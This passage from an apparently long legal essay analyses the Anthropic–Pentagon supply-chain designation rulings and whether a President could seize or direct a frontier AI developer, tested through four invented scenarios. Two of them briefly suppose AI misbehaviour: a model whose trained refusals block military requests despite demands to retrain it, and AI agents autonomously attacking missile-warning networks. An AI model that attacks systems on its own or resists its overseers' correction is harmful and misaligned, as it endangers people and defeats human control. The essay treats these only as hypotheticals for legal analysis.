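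| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, like the other acts on the statute's list. Katsas gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On this reading, the statute covers what a supplier does to its product regardless of motive, so Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

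Katsas also wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This argument avoids the weakness in Michael's first account because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to reach a model after delivery. The fear is reasonable, since testing can't reveal everything that training has put into a model, and it applies to every frontier developer.

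The court rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. National Law Review reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each use of Claude. The majority thought a chance to object after the exclusion satisfied due process because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It also noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion, which made the company's complaint about its reputation less persuasive.

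The difference between the statutes does not explain why the two courts disagreed about speech. Katsas found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Lin saw those years of good relations as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both readings of the facts are plausible, though Katsas's is harder to reconcile with the language of Hegseth's post.

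Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. She argued that when a list begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, a general phrase at the end should cover conduct of the same kind. She believed Congress had passed the 2018 Act to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and Anthropic had added its restrictions openly, so in her view it did not meet the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly states that she thought Anthropic met it.

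She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk a finding that it threatens national security. Read neutrally, the statute does seem to apply broadly. National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay. Because the provider could "deny" the government access, officials could call it a supply-chain risk.

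### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the notice the statute requires, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

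Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government opposed the petition for rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample to predict from. Even if he is right, the full court would probably focus on the 2018 Act, speech and due process, and a decision for either side might not affect the President's inherent power.

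In the meantime, Anthropic's victory in California does little for its military business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion under the 2018 Act as binding. Lin's ruling also did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, as MeriTalk noted, and the Department was already replacing it.

### Reliable tools and the seller's conditions

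The government's best argument is about reliability. A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work, and he can't know that if its maker has views about which lawful missions the software should support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, made this point about Lin's decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objected to the "operational uncertainty" that follows when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. After the September ruling, Michael wrote more bluntly that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command."

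Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a place in the chain of command. Amodei said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. His argument about autonomous weapons was about reliability. If Claude makes mistakes when it selects targets alone, a commander who depends on it for that job is worse off, and the developer is in a good position to know whether it makes them.

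Many people with military and intelligence experience took Anthropic's side. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta. In October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that Hegseth announced the result first and supplied his reasons afterward. The officials also feared that developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

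Thayer's argument is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else. Amodei agreed, so he offered to help the military switch. The argument doesn't justify letting the government force a reluctant developer to sell, which a President with command over frontier developers could do. Thayer did not claim that it does. He wrote, "A company may criticize the government and decline its business."

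### Buying, using and directing

The courts mostly ruled on government purchasing. Judge Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its own AI supplier. The D.C. Circuit went further and let the Department keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. The government won there because Congress had passed the 2018 Act, which puts the decision in the first and strongest of Jackson's three categories. The decision strongly supports the government's power as a customer.

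Neither court decided whether the military may use a model it has bought in ways the contract forbids. The Department asked for new terms rather than claiming a right to ignore Anthropic's limits, and it excluded the company when Anthropic refused. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such demands much more powerful, because a developer that refuses can lose the business of defense contractors as well as the Pentagon's. Anthropic was still able to refuse, but a company that depended on military work might have no realistic choice.

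The courts said even less about directing a developer. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic was willing to help with the phase-out that Trump threatened to enforce. The Commerce Department did give Anthropic a direct order in June, but it relied on the export laws. The closest the courts came to ruling on this concerned Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which limited whom thousands of private companies could do business with.

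That ban gave the government a good opportunity to claim inherent power. Many of the companies it covered were arms makers in the ordinary sense, and within days the country was at war with Iran. If military command extends to private weapons makers, an order to those companies should be among the easier ones to defend. But the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban, and Lin noted that they did not try to defend it. The lawyers described the civilian agencies' decisions to drop Claude as "internal IT housekeeping".

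In her 59-page opinion, Lin goes through the government's arguments in detail and mentions no claim that the President has inherent power over a frontier developer. A judge does not have to mention every argument in the briefs, but she would have had good reason to mention that one when she considered whether Trump's order had a constitutional basis. The published accounts of the D.C. Circuit's decision don't report such a claim either.

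## Four takeovers tested against the steel case

A steel mill in 1952 and a frontier developer today differ in how close their products are to weapons and in what a government would do with each after taking it over.

| | Steel mill, 1952 | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A raw material | A trained model with general uses |
| Distance from the finished weapon | Several factories away | Close for a computer attack; for an air strike, someone still has to supply aircraft, bombs and crews |
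| Military customers | Roughly 15 to more than 20 percent of output | About 0.2 percent of revenue, on the rough figures for Anthropic |
| Reason for the takeover | A strike was about to stop production | Fear of what the model can do, or the developer's refusal to supply it on military terms |
| What the government would change | Wages and terms of employment | What the developer trains, whom it serves and who holds the weights |

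Truman seized the mills to keep the same steel going to the same customers. In his order, which FindLaw prints with the opinions, he directed the managements to "continue their functions", left the companies' contracts and debts in force, and let them go on paying dividends, though Sawyer could have changed any of this.

Truman took formal control of the steel mills but barely changed what they did. A President who put an AI developer under military command would want to redirect its work. He might end sales to the public, move the best engineers to classified projects, or have them train the next model to attack foreign networks. jhallard's thought experiment describes a government that first demands access to a lab's models, then directs its work, and finally takes control.

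A defender of the takeover could argue that this helps the President, because an order about military research looks less like an attempt to settle a wage dispute. But the order also takes far more from the owners than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down.

The four cases below are invented. In each, Congress passes no new law, so the President has only existing statutes and whatever power the Constitution gives him.

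### A peacetime takeover of a whole developer

Suppose a developer has used its own money to train a general-purpose model that can break into power station control systems. Millions of people use the model for ordinary work. The country is at peace, nobody has stolen the weights, and the company's safeguards have held so far. Citing only his power as Commander in Chief, the President orders the Secretary of War to take the data centers and the weights, end public access, and put a general in charge of research.

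The best argument the President's lawyers have is that the danger is greater than it was in 1952. A steel strike would have cut the supply of ammunition, but someone who stole this model could black out cities, and nobody could recall the copies. Under Justice Clark's approach, the gravity of a crisis matters when Congress has set no procedure for handling it, and Congress has set none for a private company whose software is this dangerous.

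The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington toward nationalization. The first is a model that crosses a recognized threshold in an area such as cyberattack, especially if its maker thinks general release is unsafe. A government might plausibly want to nationalize in that case, but the development wouldn't give it the authority to do so. Justice Douglas wrote in the steel case that the emergency had not created any power and was only an occasion for using existing power.

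The developer would answer that the President has time to ask Congress, which is decisive. The model could do harm tomorrow, but it could also have done so last month and will still be able to next year. Truman lost even though a strike was only hours away when he acted. A takeover based on a lasting ability also has no natural end. Jackson complained that nobody knew what powers the government would claim once it possessed the mills, or "on what contingency it would end." That complaint applies more strongly to a general who directs research.

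This takeover probably belongs in Jackson's third category, where the President acts against the will of Congress, because Congress has set conditions for taking industrial plants and the President has met none of them. A judge who thought those laws did not apply to software might choose the second category, in which Congress is silent, but would then ask how urgent the danger was. The President would very likely lose either way, and the main uncertainty is which reasoning the court would use. The outcome would be less certain if he had good evidence that a foreign power was about to steal the model or attack with one like it. Justice Burton left open whether the President could act in that kind of emergency, and a court might then allow a short freeze.

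The developer would need a court ruling faster than the steel companies got one. The government held the mills for 55 days while the case went on, and the owners then got them back. Officials who held model weights for that long could copy them, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy.

In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies could sue for compensation if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Black replied that earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether owners could recover in the Court of Claims for property that officials took unlawfully. That doubt is a strong reason for a judge to stop the takeover of an AI developer at the start instead of leaving the developer to claim money later.

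### A military version on demand during a war

In the second case, American forces are fighting a foreign power without a declaration of war. The military uses a developer's model under a contract that rules out certain uses, including in weapons that attack people without a human decision. The President gives the developer three days to deliver a version without those limits, and it refuses. He doesn't want to run the company or interfere with its other customers.

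The President could rely on his power of military command or on the Defense Production Act, if it is still in force. If he uses the Act and it covers the order, he is in Jackson's first category, with Congress behind him. If he relies on command alone, he is probably in the third, since he has ignored the method Congress provided for compelling suppliers. A court might also decide that the Act doesn't cover this kind of order. He could then argue that Congress has said nothing on the subject, which would put him in the second category, while the developer would argue that Congress deliberately chose not to grant this power.

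Much depends on whether the version the President wants already exists. If the limits are only in the contract, as they were with Claude Gov, the unrestricted version is the same set of files, which the military may already have. Officers could use the model as they wished and let the developer sue. That would not be a takeover, and the lawsuit would be mainly about breach of contract.

The order becomes much more demanding if the model itself refuses. In jhallard's scenario, the military obtains the latest model without contractual limits, then finds that training has built refusals into the weights. The model turns down requests that look like part of an automated attack or domestic surveillance. The government demands a retrained model, and the lab answers that it has no such product. The lab adds that officials can't specify one, because nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence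 relates to the training that shapes its behavior.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts fill gaps in their procedures. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of the requests because the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer." The Defense Production Act expressly allows the President to compel companies, so his position would be stronger than the FBI's. But as Rozenshtein says, judges may still balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

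The President's best argument is the war, because soldiers' lives may depend on the software. He could cite the D.C. Circuit's wartime order of April 2026. The developer would answer that the order only let the military drop a supplier, and that Jackson left military supply to Congress even in wartime.

Under the Act, the government would have a slightly better than even chance of getting the contractual limits lifted, and a worse than even chance of getting the model retrained. If it relied only on the President's power as Commander in Chief, it would probably lose on both demands. This case is the hardest of the four to predict, and these estimates are rough. Courts have said little about the Act's broadest powers, and a judge might find reasons not to rule against a President in the middle of a war.

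It might also end before any court reached a final judgment. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. A President might not have to issue the order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker's remark that just having a possible power available is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result.

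### A weapons contractor that has stopped work

The third company makes a single product, a program that disables enemy radar, and only the armed forces may buy it. Congress appropriated the money for it, and the Air Force owns the unfinished code, which is stored on the company's servers. Halfway through development, the company stops work in a dispute over payment, and the President sends officials to take over its offices and finish the program.

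The weapon argument fits this sort of company best, because its product is plainly a weapon and it has no civilian customers. The President would rely on his power of command and his duty to carry out the laws that funded the program. His strongest argument is that the government has a contract with the company and property on its servers, two of the facts Jackson used to distinguish the 1941 aircraft-plant seizure from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But this company's owners object, whereas the aircraft maker's owners accepted the seizure.

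The company would reply that the President had a lawful route and didn't take it. Under the plant-seizure statute of 1948, he can place a compulsory order and take the plant if the company "refuses or fails" to fill the order. Clark pointed out that the equivalent laws of 1916 and 1940 had covered only refusals. The 1948 wording also covers a company that is willing to deliver but can't, so the President can't use that situation as an excuse for bypassing the statute.

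The President also could not easily claim that the procedure is too slow. In a footnote to his opinion, Clark gave examples from the First World War. On 13 September 1918 the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. It apparently did the same to the Mosler Safe Company in Ohio. Clark added that Truman's lawyers had never explained why the government could not have used the 1948 statute in time. It could apparently have ordered the steel needed for defense and had the mills ship it directly to makers of planes, tanks and ammunition.

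So the result depends on whether the President places the order first. If he does, and the company fails to deliver, he is in the first category and would very likely win. The company could still dispute the compensation, or whether a computer program is one of the "articles or materials" in the statute.

If the President skips the order, a court that followed Clark would put him in the third category. Another court might give weight to the contract and the government's property, and treat the takeover as a way of carrying out what Congress had already approved. His chances would be a little below even. A judge might well let the Air Force collect its code but leave the company with its owners. That could be of limited use to the Air Force, since the programmers who understand the code could refuse to work.

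The reason for the stoppage would matter too. If the company stopped because the Air Force had not paid its bills, it might have been entitled to do so, and a court would have less sympathy for a President who sent officials to take over instead of paying.

### Troops and a system that is attacking military networks

In the last case, AI agents on a private company's servers in Ohio have broken into military networks, including one that tracks incoming missiles. The company didn't order the attack and can't stop it. On the President's orders, soldiers enter the data center, cut the power to the servers, and leave once the attack has ended.

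The President would claim the power to defend the armed forces against attack. He would also rely on an old rule about private property in emergencies from the Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. Harmony*.

Manuel Harmony, a New York merchant, left Missouri in May 1846 with wagons of goods to sell in Mexico. He did not know that war had begun. The army let him follow its advance and trade in the places it captured, but in the province of Chihuahua he decided to go no farther. Colonel Doniphan was about to march on the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away, and had Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell force Harmony to come along. The army used his wagons and mules in a battle on the way. When the Americans left the city, Harmony had to abandon his goods, and the Mexican authorities confiscated them. He sued Mitchell, and a jury awarded him more than $90,000.

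The Supreme Court upheld the award. Chief Justice Taney accepted that an officer may take or destroy private property to keep it from the enemy, or take it for public use. But the danger must be "immediate and impending", or the need so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. A court should judge the emergency by what the officer had reasonable grounds to believe, even if his information later proves false. Honest judgment alone doesn't protect him, and neither does a superior's order. Doniphan's camp was under no threat, and he wanted the wagons for a future expedition, so the rule did not help Mitchell.

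Taney wrote, "It is the emergency that gives the right". The right should therefore end when the emergency does, or when a civil official can take over, so the rule can justify shutting down an AI system but not running a company.

An officer can do a great deal in that short time. In December 1941, as Japanese forces closed in on Manila, American army engineers prepared the oil companies' storage terminals there for demolition. The engineers destroyed the terminals on the evening of 31 December, while Japanese troops were entering the city. The owners conceded that the Army had the right to do this and sued only for compensation, which the Supreme Court denied in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952).

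Chief Justice Vinson wrote the *Caltex* opinion six months after his dissent in the steel case. He reasoned that the terminals had become "a potential weapon of great significance to the invader", and that the Army had destroyed them rather than keeping them for its own use. Harmony's case was different because the Army had used his wagons. Vinson also relied on a decision that denied compensation to the owners of a factory in Cuba, which American soldiers had destroyed because they thought it harbored germs of a contagious disease.

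Douglas and Black dissented in *Caltex*, but only over compensation. Douglas had "no doubt" that the military could choose the terminals for destruction. He and Black had taken the strictest view of presidential power in the steel case, so their agreement on this point suggests that a brief military act against a present danger doesn't conflict with that view.

The soldiers in Ohio have a similar justification. The attack is under way, and they only stop it. Congress has neither clearly authorized nor clearly forbidden this, which puts the President in Jackson's second category. Jackson expected disputes in that category to depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory, and an attack on missile-warning systems is among the most urgent events a President could face.

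The company's best argument is that someone other than the military could have stopped the attack in time. An FBI agent or the building's owner can also switch off a server. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, and cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5. Calling the cloud provider might well be quicker than sending soldiers. If nobody made that call, the company could argue that the civil authorities could have acted in time.

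It could also cite a law Jackson mentioned in the steel case, which bars the President from using the army to enforce ordinary laws unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The objection would be serious if the soldiers arrested the staff or searched the offices for evidence, and it could move those acts into the third category. But cutting the power to protect the military's own networks looks much more like defense than police work.

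The President would very likely win on the shutdown itself. Some doubt remains because Harmony was in Mexico and the oil terminals were in a city the enemy was entering, while Ohio is neither foreign nor under invasion. But Taney wrote that an officer far from home has no more power over a citizen's property than he would have at home in similar circumstances, so the rule seems to apply in both places. Soldiers might also cut off the wrong machines, since attackers often route their work through other people's computers without their knowledge. Taney's test would protect the soldiers if they had good reason to believe they had found the source of the attack.

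The President's position would change if, after the attack, the soldiers stayed, copied the weights, and began using the model for their own operations. They would then be doing roughly what Doniphan did, taking private property for the next campaign, and would need some other authority for it.

The government would probably have to pay for that use as well. It might owe nothing for the shutdown alone. Even Douglas, who wanted to compensate the oil companies, noted that the Army had not destroyed their terminals as a public nuisance, but a system that is breaking into missile-warning networks comes close to being one.

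### Which facts change the result

Small changes in these stories can move a takeover from one of Jackson's categories to another.

| Takeover | Changed fact | Category before | Category after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole developer in peacetime | Congress approves the takeover afterward | Probably third | First |
| Whole developer in peacetime | Congress votes down a bill to allow such takeovers | Third, or arguably second | Clearly third |
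| Military version in wartime | The President stops using the Defense Production Act and relies on command alone | First, if the Act covers the order | Probably third |
| Weapons contractor | The President places a compulsory order and the company fails to fill it | Probably third | First |
| System attacking military networks | The attack ends and the soldiers stay to use the model | Second | Probably third |

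Congress could approve a takeover after the fact. Douglas accepted in the steel case that a President might seize property and Congress might then ratify the seizure. But he wrote that the condemnation would not be lawful until Congress acted, so a President who counted on later approval could lose in court before it came.

The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. A draft is little evidence of what Congress wants. But if Congress debated a power to take over AI developers and refused to grant it, the developers could cite that vote against a takeover, as the steel companies cited the 1947 vote.

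None of the changes in the table concerns whether the product is a weapon, and changing the product makes little difference. Suppose the contractor that stopped work makes combat boots under the same kind of contract, and has a warehouse full of leather that belongs to the Army. The President could place a compulsory order for boots and take the factory if the company failed to deliver. If he took the factory without placing the order, he would have the same trouble as before. A chemical company with tanks of chlorine beside a city could do terrible harm, but a President who took it over in peacetime would face the same objection that he had time to go to Congress.

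Vinson called the oil terminals in Manila a potential weapon, but he decided the case by following an earlier decision about railroad bridges that Union troops had destroyed in the Civil War to slow the Confederate advance. That decision depended on an enemy being about to use the bridges, not on anyone calling them weapons.

The label "weapon" can still be a useful clue, because a purpose-made weapon usually comes with a military contract, money from Congress and a single customer, and those facts help a President. The label can also matter when a statute refers to arms. Where Congress is silent, a judge deciding how grave an emergency is would certainly want to know what a model can do, but could learn that from the tests and intelligence reports without deciding whether the model is a weapon.

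Supporters of the President's claim have one way to make the word "weapon" matter more, which is to argue that his command over weapons is exclusive and extends to the companies that make them. A President wins even in Jackson's third category if the power belongs to him alone. If they were right, calling a model a weapon would settle the first three cases, and the conditions Congress has set would not bind him. He could take over the radar contractor without placing an order, and the general could move into the developer's offices in peacetime. The argument is valid, but it assumes the power in dispute.
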